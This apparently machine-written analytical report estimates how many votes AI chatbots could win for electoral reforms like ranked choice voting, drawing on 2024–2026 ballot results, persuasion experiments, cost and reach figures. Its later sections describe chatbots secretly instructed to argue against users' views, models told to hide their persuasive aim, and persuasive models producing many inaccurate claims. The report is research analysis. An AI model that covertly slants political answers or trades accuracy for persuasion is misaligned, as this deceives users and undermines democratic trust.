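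In the imaginary state, a mail campaign as effective as Oregon's would convert between 25,000 and 60,000 of the 2 million voters. That is a serious contribution, but the reformers need 80,001. If the campaign instead reached 40% of voters and moved them by Kalla and Broockman's average of 3.23 points, it would convert about 26,000.

Even these estimates may be too high. In an experiment, the other side's campaign reaches both groups of voters, so it doesn't affect the comparison. In a real contest, opponents can send their own persuasive guides, and the two campaigns may largely cancel out. All the ballot measure experiments also took place shortly before the vote, so they can't show whether a voter convinced in June would still be convinced in November.

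### Reform at the ballot box in 2024 and 2026

American reformers had an unusually good chance to test their arguments in November 2024. They raised about $110 million for statewide measures, far more than their opponents, according to ABC News' *Voters rejected historic election reforms across the US*. Unite America, a group that wants to end party primaries, spent around $70 million that year.

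Several of the proposals included an all-candidate primary, in which candidates of every party compete on one ballot and a fixed number advance to the general election. The proposals otherwise differed considerably, according to Ballotpedia's *Results of election policy ballot measures at the November 5, 2024 election* (2024).

| Place | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Idaho | All-candidate primary with four going through, then ranked choice voting | Rejected |
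| Nevada | The same, with five going through | Rejected, after approval in 2022 |
| Arizona | All-candidate primary, with ranked choice voting if three or more went through | Rejected |
| Arizona | Compulsory party primaries | Rejected |
| Montana | All-candidate primary with four going through | Rejected |
| Montana | A majority needed to win | Rejected |
| South Dakota | All-candidate primary with two going through | Rejected |
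| Oregon | Ranked choice voting | Rejected |
| Alaska | Repeal of its all-candidate primary and ranked choice voting | Rejected |
| Missouri | Ban on ranked choice voting, along with a ban on noncitizen voting | Approved |
| Washington, D.C. | Ranked choice voting, and party primaries open to unaffiliated voters | Approved |

Washington's vote was 73% to 27%. Nevada voted twice, because its constitutional initiatives need approval at two elections in a row, and both votes were close. IVN's *The Parties Strike Back*, from an outlet that supports the reforms, reports that voters rejected the initiative by about the same margin by which they had approved it. Alaska kept its system by 743 votes.

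In 2026 Alaskans voted on repeal again, and the result was clearer this time. In the unofficial count of 13 November, which Percival reports, 53.52% opposed repeal and 46.48% supported it, a gap of 18,655 votes. Sundlee (2026), in *Alaskans Vote to Keep Their Model Election System*, written for the pro-reform Sightline Institute, credits the system with closer races and more choice. Alaskans may have come to like the system, but a change in who voted could also produce this result without anyone changing their mind about voting systems. The repeal was mainly a Republican cause, as Stone (2026) reported in *Early results show Alaskans narrowly rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting*, and Alaska's Democrats had a good year, with their candidate for governor winning outright on first choices.

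Massachusetts voters rejected nonpartisan primaries but approved Election Day registration on the same ballot, allowing people to register and vote in one visit (Smith, 2026, *Mass. just tackled 9 ballot questions*). They also voted to open the legislature's and governor's records to the public. More than 86% supported that proposal, the most for any of the nine questions (Ruiz-Macias, 2026, *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions*).

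Nobody knows how the 2024 proposals would have done without the $110 million, so the defeats don't show that the money had no effect. Suppose a reform would have won 42% of the vote with no campaign, and the campaign added three points, about the average in the experiments. The reform would still lose with 45%, and newspapers would call the campaign a failure even though it worked as well as such campaigns usually do. The defeats do show that a large financial advantage doesn't guarantee a win, as one would expect from the experiments.

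### Why reforms lose

After the 2024 defeats, Alan Durning of the Sightline Institute warned that people often learn the wrong lessons from misfortune (Durning, 2024, *Election Reform Measures Lost; Election Reform Didn't*). People drew many lessons from those defeats, but most conflict with at least one of the results.

Voters may simply prefer the system they have. "The status quo won this year," said Deb Otis of FairVote, which campaigns for ranked choice voting, in OPB's *Ballot measures to upend state election systems failed across the country* (2024). Arizona voters, for example, rejected both a proposal to abolish party primaries and a conflicting proposal to make them compulsory, which left the existing rules in place. The same preference would help ranked choice voting once it is in place. Alaskans have twice refused to repeal it, and voters in Bloomington, Minnesota, also refused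 to do so in 2024.

But voters do approve some changes to election rules. Nevadans approved a voter identification requirement the same day they rejected ranked choice voting, Connecticut opened the way to postal voting without an excuse, and Massachusetts approved Election Day registration. In 2026, voters in eight other states backed what Ken Cuccinelli, a conservative opponent of the Massachusetts primary proposal, calls election integrity measures (Cuccinelli, 2026, *Massachusetts Said No To A Jungle Primary*). Many of the successful changes concern who may vote, or how people register and prove their identity, rather than how the winner is chosen. Voters may find such changes easier to picture.

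Ranked choice voting's complexity seems to be part of the problem. Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform* reports that, according to exit polls, opponents thought the system too complicated, expected it to confuse voters, and felt that it violated "one person, one vote". Portland, Oregon, first used it in the same election in which Oregonians rejected it statewide. The mayoral race had 19 candidates and took 19 rounds to count, and about a fifth of voters skipped the council races. Reformers also can't easily justify the added complexity by arguing that it changes who wins, because Associated Press reporters examined nearly 150 ranked choice races that autumn and found only three winners who had trailed on first choices.

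Complexity cannot explain every defeat of electoral reform. An all-candidate primary in which the top two advance is among the simplest reforms, but South Dakotans rejected one in 2024. Oregonians had rejected one in 2014, by about 67% to 33% with most precincts counted (Gauthier, 2014).

In that earlier Oregon vote, both major parties led the opposition. Reformers often blame party opposition for such defeats, and this explanation fits well with Kalla and Broockman's theory. A ballot measure has no party label, but party leaders can supply one by telling their supporters how to vote. A campaign for the measure may then face some of the same resistance as a campaign for a candidate. Trump has attacked Alaska's voting system for years (Bohrer, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries*). But party opposition doesn't always succeed. The Democratic Party in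 Washington, D.C., one of the most Democratic cities in the country, opposed ranked choice voting and lost by 46 points.

Some reformers blame the 2024 defeats on combining several changes in one measure. IVN points out that every measure that year combining nonpartisan primaries with ranked choice voting failed, and supporters have considered separating the two. Combining them may lose a reform some votes, since a voter who dislikes either change has a reason to reject both. But voters also rejected ranked choice voting without a new primary in Oregon and a new primary without ranked choice voting in South Dakota. And a combined measure passed in Missouri, perhaps because its ban on noncitizen voting was popular enough to carry its ban on ranked choice voting.

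Opponents can also easily portray a reform that relies on large national donors as an outsiders' project. In Alaska, defenders of ranked choice voting could make a similar argument against the 2026 repeal, because Elon Musk was among its donors and it would also have scrapped rules that make political groups reveal the true source of their money. It is unknown whether these arguments changed any votes. Defend Oregon's guides worked even though the group had raised 80% of its 2008 budget from seven donors, but most people who read them probably didn't know who had paid.

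FairVote Action, FairVote's campaigning arm, blames the campaigns more than the voters. *Organizing Gets the Goods*, by Hulawale, Dowling and Rose, summarises its study, which draws on 45 interviews and focuses on five of the 2024 contests. Campaigns spent 70% to 82% of their budgets on paid media and as little as 1% on grassroots work, and most began serious contact with voters only six to eight months before the election. In Colorado, 57% of voters made their final decision in the last week, when opposition messages were fresh. In Washington, DC, organisers started in 2019 and concentrated on two wards where support was low. Support in those wards rose from roughly 55% in May 2023 to at least 70% on election day.

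This is the movement's own account of its defeats, and it relies heavily on one success. Washington's voters approve most ballot measures, and ranked choice voting has won 33 of the last 34 city votes nationwide, so the campaign started from a strong position. Hulawale and colleagues also argue that mailers raise awareness but rarely persuade, which is hard to reconcile with what happened in Oregon. In some of the experiments they cite, personal visits got more people to vote, but that doesn't prove that visits change opinions.

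For an AI campaign, the most important claim by Hulawale and colleagues is that endorsements shape votes while factual knowledge rarely does. They cite research finding that campaign spending teaches people who has endorsed a measure but does not reliably teach them what the measure would do. The Oregon guides can't settle the matter, because they contained both factual summaries and recommendations. If the claim is right, a chatbot could explain vote transfers perfectly and still win few votes, because many voters want the opinion of somebody they trust. But Hulawale and colleagues also say that voters unsure about a measure tend to vote no. Some of those voters might vote yes if a chatbot answered their questions well, which a leaflet or a 30-second advertisement cannot do.

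## How much AI arguments change minds and actions

Persuasive chatbots change people's minds, at least when researchers pay participants to talk to them. In the largest experiments, one conversation moved opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Most of that change seems to fade within months, though, and the arguments that change opinions most are not the most effective at getting people to act.

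### The average effect

In the British experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 adults each talk to one of 19 models, which argued an assigned side of one of 707 political issues. On average, a conversation raised agreement with that side by 9.4 points out of 100, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed beforehand, the average increase was 15.2 points.

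A reform campaign should care more about the 15.2 figure, because it has to win over opponents. But people who disagree also have more room to move. On a 100-point scale, someone who starts at 20 can rise by 80 points, compared with only 20 for someone who starts at 80.

The written messages in the same experiments were also surprisingly persuasive, moving readers by 6.1 points with one model and 6.9 with another. A campaign that can't get voters to chat could still get much of the benefit from a good email, if people read it.

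### A ballot measure in Massachusetts

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences in real elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations left the two groups 2.9 points further apart on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates. In Canada's federal election and Poland's presidential election, both in 2025, the gap was about 10 points. These figures compare models arguing for opposing sides, so each model's own effect was smaller, at around 5 points in Canada.

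The weak American result is unsurprising, since ordinary campaigns have little effect in presidential races. The same researchers also ran the experiment on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure, the closest anyone has come to testing a chatbot on something like a reform vote. They explained the measure to participants, asked them to place themselves on a scale from 0 ("strongly no") to 100 ("strongly yes"), and had them write down their reasons. The researchers gave the model those reasons and a rating of the person's support, and told it to tailor its arguments to them, use everyday language and keep each reply under about 200 words. People in the control group talked to a model that tried to convince them that cats are better than dogs.

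The researchers then made a different comparison for each kind of voter.

| Starting position | People | Comparison | Difference in support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents (below 20) | 99 | Vote-yes model against cats and dogs | 14.8 points higher |
| In between (20 to 80) | 193 | Vote-yes model against vote-no model | 22.7 points higher |
| Strong supporters (above 80) | 209 | Vote-no model against cats and dogs | 5.6 points lower |

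The 14.8-point effect among strong opponents is large, but these people started very low. The estimates by Lin and colleagues imply that after talking to the vote-yes model, they averaged somewhere between 22 and 29 out of 100. A few may have changed sides, but most probably still meant to vote no. The group was also small, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

A campaign would win more votes among the people in between. A voter who starts at 45 needs to move only a little to switch sides, and on an obscure measure many voters may be in that position. The 22.7-point gap, however, is between people who heard only the yes case and people who heard only the no case. If the two models were equally effective, each moved its listeners by about 11 points.

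Ranked choice voting may be easier to argue for than psychedelics because fewer people have strong feelings about vote transfers. But it may also be harder, because a chatbot has to use some of its few minutes to explain how the voting system works, while most people can already picture a drug and what might go wrong with it.

### Chatbots against advertisements and skilled humans

In experiments, AI chatbots became more persuasive than short campaign advertisements during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, only matched an advertisement in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, but newer models were more persuasive when Chen, Kalla and Le repeated the comparison that August for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper in-state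 college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. That estimate comes from the earlier study because a technical fault in the later one showed participants a blank page instead of the video.

These percentages count people who came to support a policy, so they are closer to votes than the average ratings in the British experiments. Even so, an advertisement that gains 13.5 points in a survey is very unlikely to gain that much in a real campaign.

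The ratio of the chatbots' effect to the advertisement's may be more informative than either effect alone. The chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as the advertisement on immigration and 2.3 times on the minimum wage. Multiplying Kalla and Broockman's average of 3.23 points for real ballot measure campaigns by 1.5 and 2.3 gives roughly 5 to 7 points for a chatbot. This is a crude guess, since most of those campaigns used mail, phone calls and visits rather than advertisements. If it is about right, and the campaign in the imaginary state gets 40% of voters to talk to a chatbot, it would convert between 39,000 and 60,000 people, fewer than the 80,001 it needs.

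Chatbots can also be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people by 4.6 points more than that. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had each held a median of about 10,000 conversations, moved people by 6.9 points, and the AI exceeded that by 5.9 points. Everyone had to type, which presumably suited the canvassers less well than talking to people at their doors.

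Among people who were opposed at first, 48% supported the model's position after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. Some of these people might have changed their answer anyway, but that can't explain the difference. The AI's lead was slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue, which is encouraging for anyone explaining an unfamiliar voting system.

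### Why facts seem to matter

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several things at once in the 2025 experiments to find out what makes one model more persuasive than another. Model size mattered somewhat. Ten times as much computing power in the initial training went with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion.

Training a model to persuade could matter more, raising its effect by as much as 51%. The successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the reader. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Reform groups and their opponents could therefore both have persuasive chatbots, even with little money.

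Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to reframe the issue in terms of the person's moral values did worse than those with the basic instruction, as did models that imitated deep canvassing, a technique in which canvassers draw out voters' own experiences.

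Tailoring arguments to each person added very little to their persuasive effect. The researchers gave models each person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them with details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told one model to ignore the participant's views and even their questions, and the loss of persuasion was too small to distinguish from zero. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

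The one-sided tailored campaign would therefore gain almost nothing, perhaps half a point, by fitting its arguments to each voter. Using one published set of arguments for everyone would meet much of Altman's objection.

Hackenburg and colleagues think most of these results are explained by information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. The changes that made models more persuasive generally also made them produce more claims. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested.

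This was only a correlation, but the contest with the debaters provided a better test. The AI normally sent 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The AI seems to win mainly by saying more. In Canada and Poland, too, models that were not allowed to use facts lost more than half their effect.

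Chen, Kalla and Le are less convinced. They point out that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general. In their experiments, telling models to use information helped some and hurt others. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and statistics were no more persuasive than others, but those that urged people to do something, such as calling their representative, were considerably more persuasive. The researchers did not assign these styles at random, so a model may have suggested calling a representative because the person already seemed to agree.

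Information probably accounts for much of the persuasive effect of AI arguments on average, but it is unclear why more of it persuades people better. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the last one is right, a campaign for ranked choice voting could win voters over without helping them understand it.

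### The cost in accuracy

More claims also meant more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The March version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and about 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

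The researchers also estimated the effect of a campaign chatbot that combined the most persuasive model, instructions, training and tailoring. It would move people by 15.9 points on average and opponents by 26.1. It would also make 22.5 factual claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

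Telling models to make things up did not make them more persuasive, so the falsehoods themselves don't seem to be what persuades. They probably appear because a model that has to make many claims runs short of good ones. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and that people's sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

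A campaign therefore can't rely on voters to catch its chatbot's mistakes, and even an honest sponsor could mislead thousands of people without noticing. The problem may be manageable on a narrow subject. A group promoting ranked choice voting, for example, could write down everything it knows to be true about the system and restrict the chatbot to that. The claims in the Massachusetts experiment had a median accuracy of 90 out of 100, with no detectable difference between the yes and no sides. In the 2026 contest, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, but others were much less accurate.

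Candour may also make a campaign less persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le found that people changed their views less in conversations where the model admitted uncertainty or discussed trade-offs, as the open campaign promises to do when someone asks about exhausted ballots. This is another correlation, and models may hedge more with sceptical people. Still, it would be rash to assume that the most honest version of a campaign is also the most persuasive.

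### Getting people to sign

Hackenburg and colleagues' two 2026 studies both included the Electoral Reform Society's petition for seats in parliament to match how people vote. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked to sign. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, and the results were fairly similar across petitions.

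The effects on opinions and on signing were almost unrelated in size, and they depended on different techniques. In the second study, a model that gave people facts about the issue was among the best at changing their opinions but the worst at getting them to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Signing rose more when models helped people plan when and how they would act (21.2 points) or led them step by step from shared values to a pledge (20.6 points). It rose most, by 23.7 points, with a model that could mix all the techniques. People who felt they had learned a lot changed their minds more but were no more likely to sign.

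Telling supporters more about a reform gives them little extra reason to act, because they have already made up their minds. They need somebody to ask them to act, and perhaps to keep them from putting it off. People who doubt the reform need a reason to change their minds.

A campaign for ranked choice voting would have to collect signatures and win the vote, and should probably treat these as separate campaigns. To collect signatures, it would look for the 46% who already agree and use a chatbot that asks for a commitment. If people signed a ballot petition as readily as an online one, the rates in the two studies would give one extra signature for every five to eight conversations. Alaska requires 34,098 signatures, which would take about 173,000 to 266,000 conversations. To win the vote, the campaign would look for people who are undecided or mildly opposed and give them information.

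AI arguments do less to get the same supporters to vote. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, a model argued for people's preferred candidate and encouraged them to vote, but this raised their stated likelihood of voting by only 2 or 3 points out of 100. Many of these people had already said they were certain to vote.

AI can also raise money, which reform groups need. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity raised it by 7 pence.

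### How long it lasts, and who was listening

Follow-up surveys suggest that most of the effect of a conversation in June would be gone by November. A month after the first British experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people who had talked to an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

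A campaign would do better to hold its conversations in the last few weeks, when opponents are also loudest, or to talk to the same people more than once. Repetition might prevent the decay, but these follow-ups only measured what was left of the effect of earlier conversations and did not test a reminder. The 1.9 points helps answer the suspicion that participants only tell researchers what they seem to want to hear, since politeness is unlikely to last ten months.

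Researchers also paid all these participants. Conversations in the 2026 contest lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters will volunteer to spend that long discussing vote transfers. People who would decline such a conversation may also respond differently from those who accept. The setting makes a large difference, as Velez and colleagues found when they compared one open conversation with eight weeks of hidden arguments.

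It is also unclear how much participants knew about the AI's aim. According to a Nature Asia press release (2025), people in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but the instructions in the American experiment described it as neutral and non-judgemental. In the petition experiments, the researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. An open campaign would have to announce its purpose at the start, and some voters would presumably argue back harder or end the conversation.

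## Whether the arguments would reach enough people

A campaign can't count on the attention that researchers paid for, and some of the people it persuades will have changed their minds back by election day. Multiplying reach by effect therefore overstates the votes it gains, which are roughly

voters reached × average effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts until the vote.

Most research on persuasion measures how messages affect people who have already received them. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that this emphasis is wrong because reach varies far more than persuasiveness. A widely seen post can reach hundreds of times as many people as a typical one, but even an excellent argument is rarely a hundred times as persuasive as an average one.

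### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best test so far of how much a chatbot persuades people who use it for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, even though the researchers paid participants.

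Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. The researchers then randomly chose 1,422 of the 3,160 participants who were still active, and secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against those participants' views on universal basic income. It was told to argue briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the user had already brought up a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. The other 1,738 participants used an unmodified chatbot, and 632 of them had the single open conversation at the end.

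Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion on basic income by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the open conversation did. Basic income should have been an easy subject, because few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits naturally into a conversation about money or work.

One reason is that the arguments often didn't come up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-argument group to encounter them, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and by the end 60% had encountered the arguments. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with the changes, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

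Low exposure can't be the whole explanation, because even the people who encountered the argument barely changed their opinions. Velez and colleagues estimate the effect on them at 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their opinions was no larger.

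The most likely explanation is that a passing remark is a weak argument. The sentences that mentioned basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. The effect may also have worn off quickly. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey, the effect was about three times the overall figure, but they were not randomly assigned to that group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

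Secret instructions can do more when people are already discussing the subject. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. With some of them, it secretly argued that social media is good for mental health, and with the rest it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and by the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03 and too small to distinguish from zero.

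A company that wanted to promote ranked choice voting would do best with users who ask about the ballot, but users don't seem to ask very often. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation. The share of people who ask at least once before an election must be higher than the share of conversations, since many people have dozens of conversations a month. But the people who ask are probably the most interested in politics, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

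Users also noticed the slant. They rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the unmodified version did, by about an eighth of a point on five-point scales, and were a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. These differences are small, and during the eight weeks both groups trusted their chatbot equally and used it about as often. A company could make the arguments longer or more frequent, but that would make them easier to notice. Outside auditors could also detect the slant by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change.

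The experiment could underestimate or overestimate what a real company might achieve. The researchers only instructed the model to persuade, whereas a company could train it to. Real users may also have relied on a chatbot for years, and they wouldn't have agreed to take part in a study that might expose them to persuasive information. On the other hand, the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose basic income, an easy subject because people often ask chatbots about money and work. Ranked choice voting would come up less often, because people seldom ask about anything that leads naturally to vote transfers.

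### What a conversation costs

An open campaign has to find people willing to discuss the reform. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, estimates the cost of finding them. In one of their experiments, a chatbot raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks. They took the 5 points as the lasting effect of a conversation and tried three ways of finding people to talk to.

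| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

In the Meta trial, the model cost about five cents per conversation, so nearly all the money went on getting people to take part. That fits Simon and Altay's argument that AI makes messages cheaper to write but not to deliver.

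For comparison, the researchers put the cost of ordinary persuasion at $100 per voter, based on YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. The version published in a journal in 2026 gives almost the same figures, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

This comparison favors the chatbot too much. Survey participants are told to pay attention to an advertisement, so its effect on people at home will be smaller. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, reasoning that real campaigns often achieve very little and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. For the chatbot, they assumed that 100% of the effect would remain. With the experts' median, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far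 less than any of the chatbots.

The 100% figure may be about right for Prolific, where a campaign would be paying similar people to do the same thing. It is more doubtful for Meta, because the transcripts suggested that people who came through its advertisements were less willing to engage or less easily persuaded.

Oregon's voting guides are a more useful comparison because Rogers and Middleton measured their effect in official election results. A guide to a single measure would cost $22, in 2008 prices, for each vote it added to the margin. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so each switch would cost about $44, which is close to the lowest estimate for a chatbot.

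Chen and colleagues see scale as the bigger problem. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes nationwide. On Meta, 8,253 people saw an advertisement for the chatbot, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to it. If the campaign in the imaginary state showed that advertisement to all 2 million voters and they responded at the same rate, it would have about 17,700 conversations and, at 5 points each, gain about 885 votes.

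### AI texts in the 2026 midterms

In 2026, American campaigns also tried starting conversations by text. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided, offering a virtual assistant to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. More than 1.1 million people received texts and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Convos, the company behind the assistant, supplies it only with material from the client. Convos told Deseret News (2026) that anyone it texts can send more questions to the same number for the rest of the campaign.

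By July, Convos was about halfway to its goal of working with 100 campaigns that year, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). A person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when a voter replies. Another company, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. One of its partners said that 5% to 10% of people reply, that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, and that a few talk for hours. These figures come from a company selling the service, but they are consistent if most replies are too brief to count as a conversation.

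Some campaigns used chatbots mainly to listen to voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters because he wanted them to feel heard. The chatbots record what voters care about, which a reform group might find useful even if it persuaded nobody. The group could learn, for instance, whether people worry more about exhausted ballots or delayed results.

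These efforts started conversations at similar rates. About 0.9% of people responded to the texts in Wisconsin, Vector Political had roughly one conversation for every hundred texts, and about 1.2% of the people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1 wrote at least one message to the chatbot. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, predicted in The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots outside an experiment.

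Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many votes AI texting wins. Taylor's easy win is little evidence of the assistant's effect, because Taylor would have won such a one-sided race without it. The closest evidence is about ordinary campaign texts, which raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*. That is one extra voter for every 400 people texted. At that rate, a reform group that needs 160,001 extra supporters at the polls would have to text far more people than live in the state.

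Text campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people at the start that they are talking to a virtual assistant. This probably makes the campaigns only slightly less persuasive, if at all. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, labelling the chatbot as an AI made no detectable difference to how much it persuaded them. Also disclosing that it was trying to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. An open campaign would have to make that second disclosure and could lose much of its effect.

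Disclosure might also reduce reach. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain how they would react to different kinds of campaign contact. People were more inclined to avoid a campaign in future if it openly set out to persuade them or if it used a chatbot rather than a person. Using a chatbot did not consistently make them less willing to take part in the conversation itself. A campaign that texts everyone may therefore reach its 1% but make some of the others harder to reach next time.

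### The sum for 2 million voters

In the imaginary state, the campaign needs 80,001 no voters to switch. How many conversations would that take? The calculation depends on four assumptions.

- The same 2 million people vote whatever the campaign does.
- Each conversation is with a different voter.
- For every 100 people who talk to the chatbot, ten more vote yes than otherwise would have.
- Opponents don't respond.

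The third assumption is optimistic. Chatbots moved opposing voters by 10 points or more in many of the experiments described in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), but the participants were usually paid and often gave ratings rather than votes.

With a 10-point effect, the campaign needs about 800,000 conversations, or one with two in every five voters. At $2.39 to $3.68 each, they would cost between $1.9 million and $2.9 million. A movement that raised about $110 million in 2024 could afford that, but it would have much more trouble finding 800,000 people willing to talk. If it texted all 2 million voters and 1% of them held a conversation, it would have 20,000 conversations and gain 2,000 votes. Reaching 800,000 would take 80 million texts, or 40 to every voter, and the fortieth text would have to draw as many conversations as the first.

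Some of the effect will also fade. If only a third of it lasts until the vote, the campaign would need 2.4 million conversations, more than the number of voters in the state. Even if every voter talked to the chatbot once, only about 66,700 would switch, and the proposal would lose with 49.3% of the vote.

A reasonable guess is that a third of the effect of a conversation held a month before the vote would remain on voting day. Slightly more than that remained after a month in the first British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the effect in Chen and colleagues' experiment fell by a similar proportion, from 13 points to 5. But on an average of three related questions in Chen and colleagues' experiment, 57% of the effect remained after five weeks. At that rate the campaign would need about 1.4 million conversations. It could avoid most of the fading by waiting until the last few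 days before the vote, but then it would have only those days to find 800,000 willing people.

A hidden-instruction campaign doesn't have to recruit anyone, because the company already has users. Suppose half of the state's voters regularly use its chatbot and the instruction shifts their votes by 1 point, the effect Velez and colleagues found in their hypothetical vote. That 1-point effect already accounts for people who never see the argument. The company would gain 10,000 votes, five times as many as the texting campaign, at almost no direct cost.

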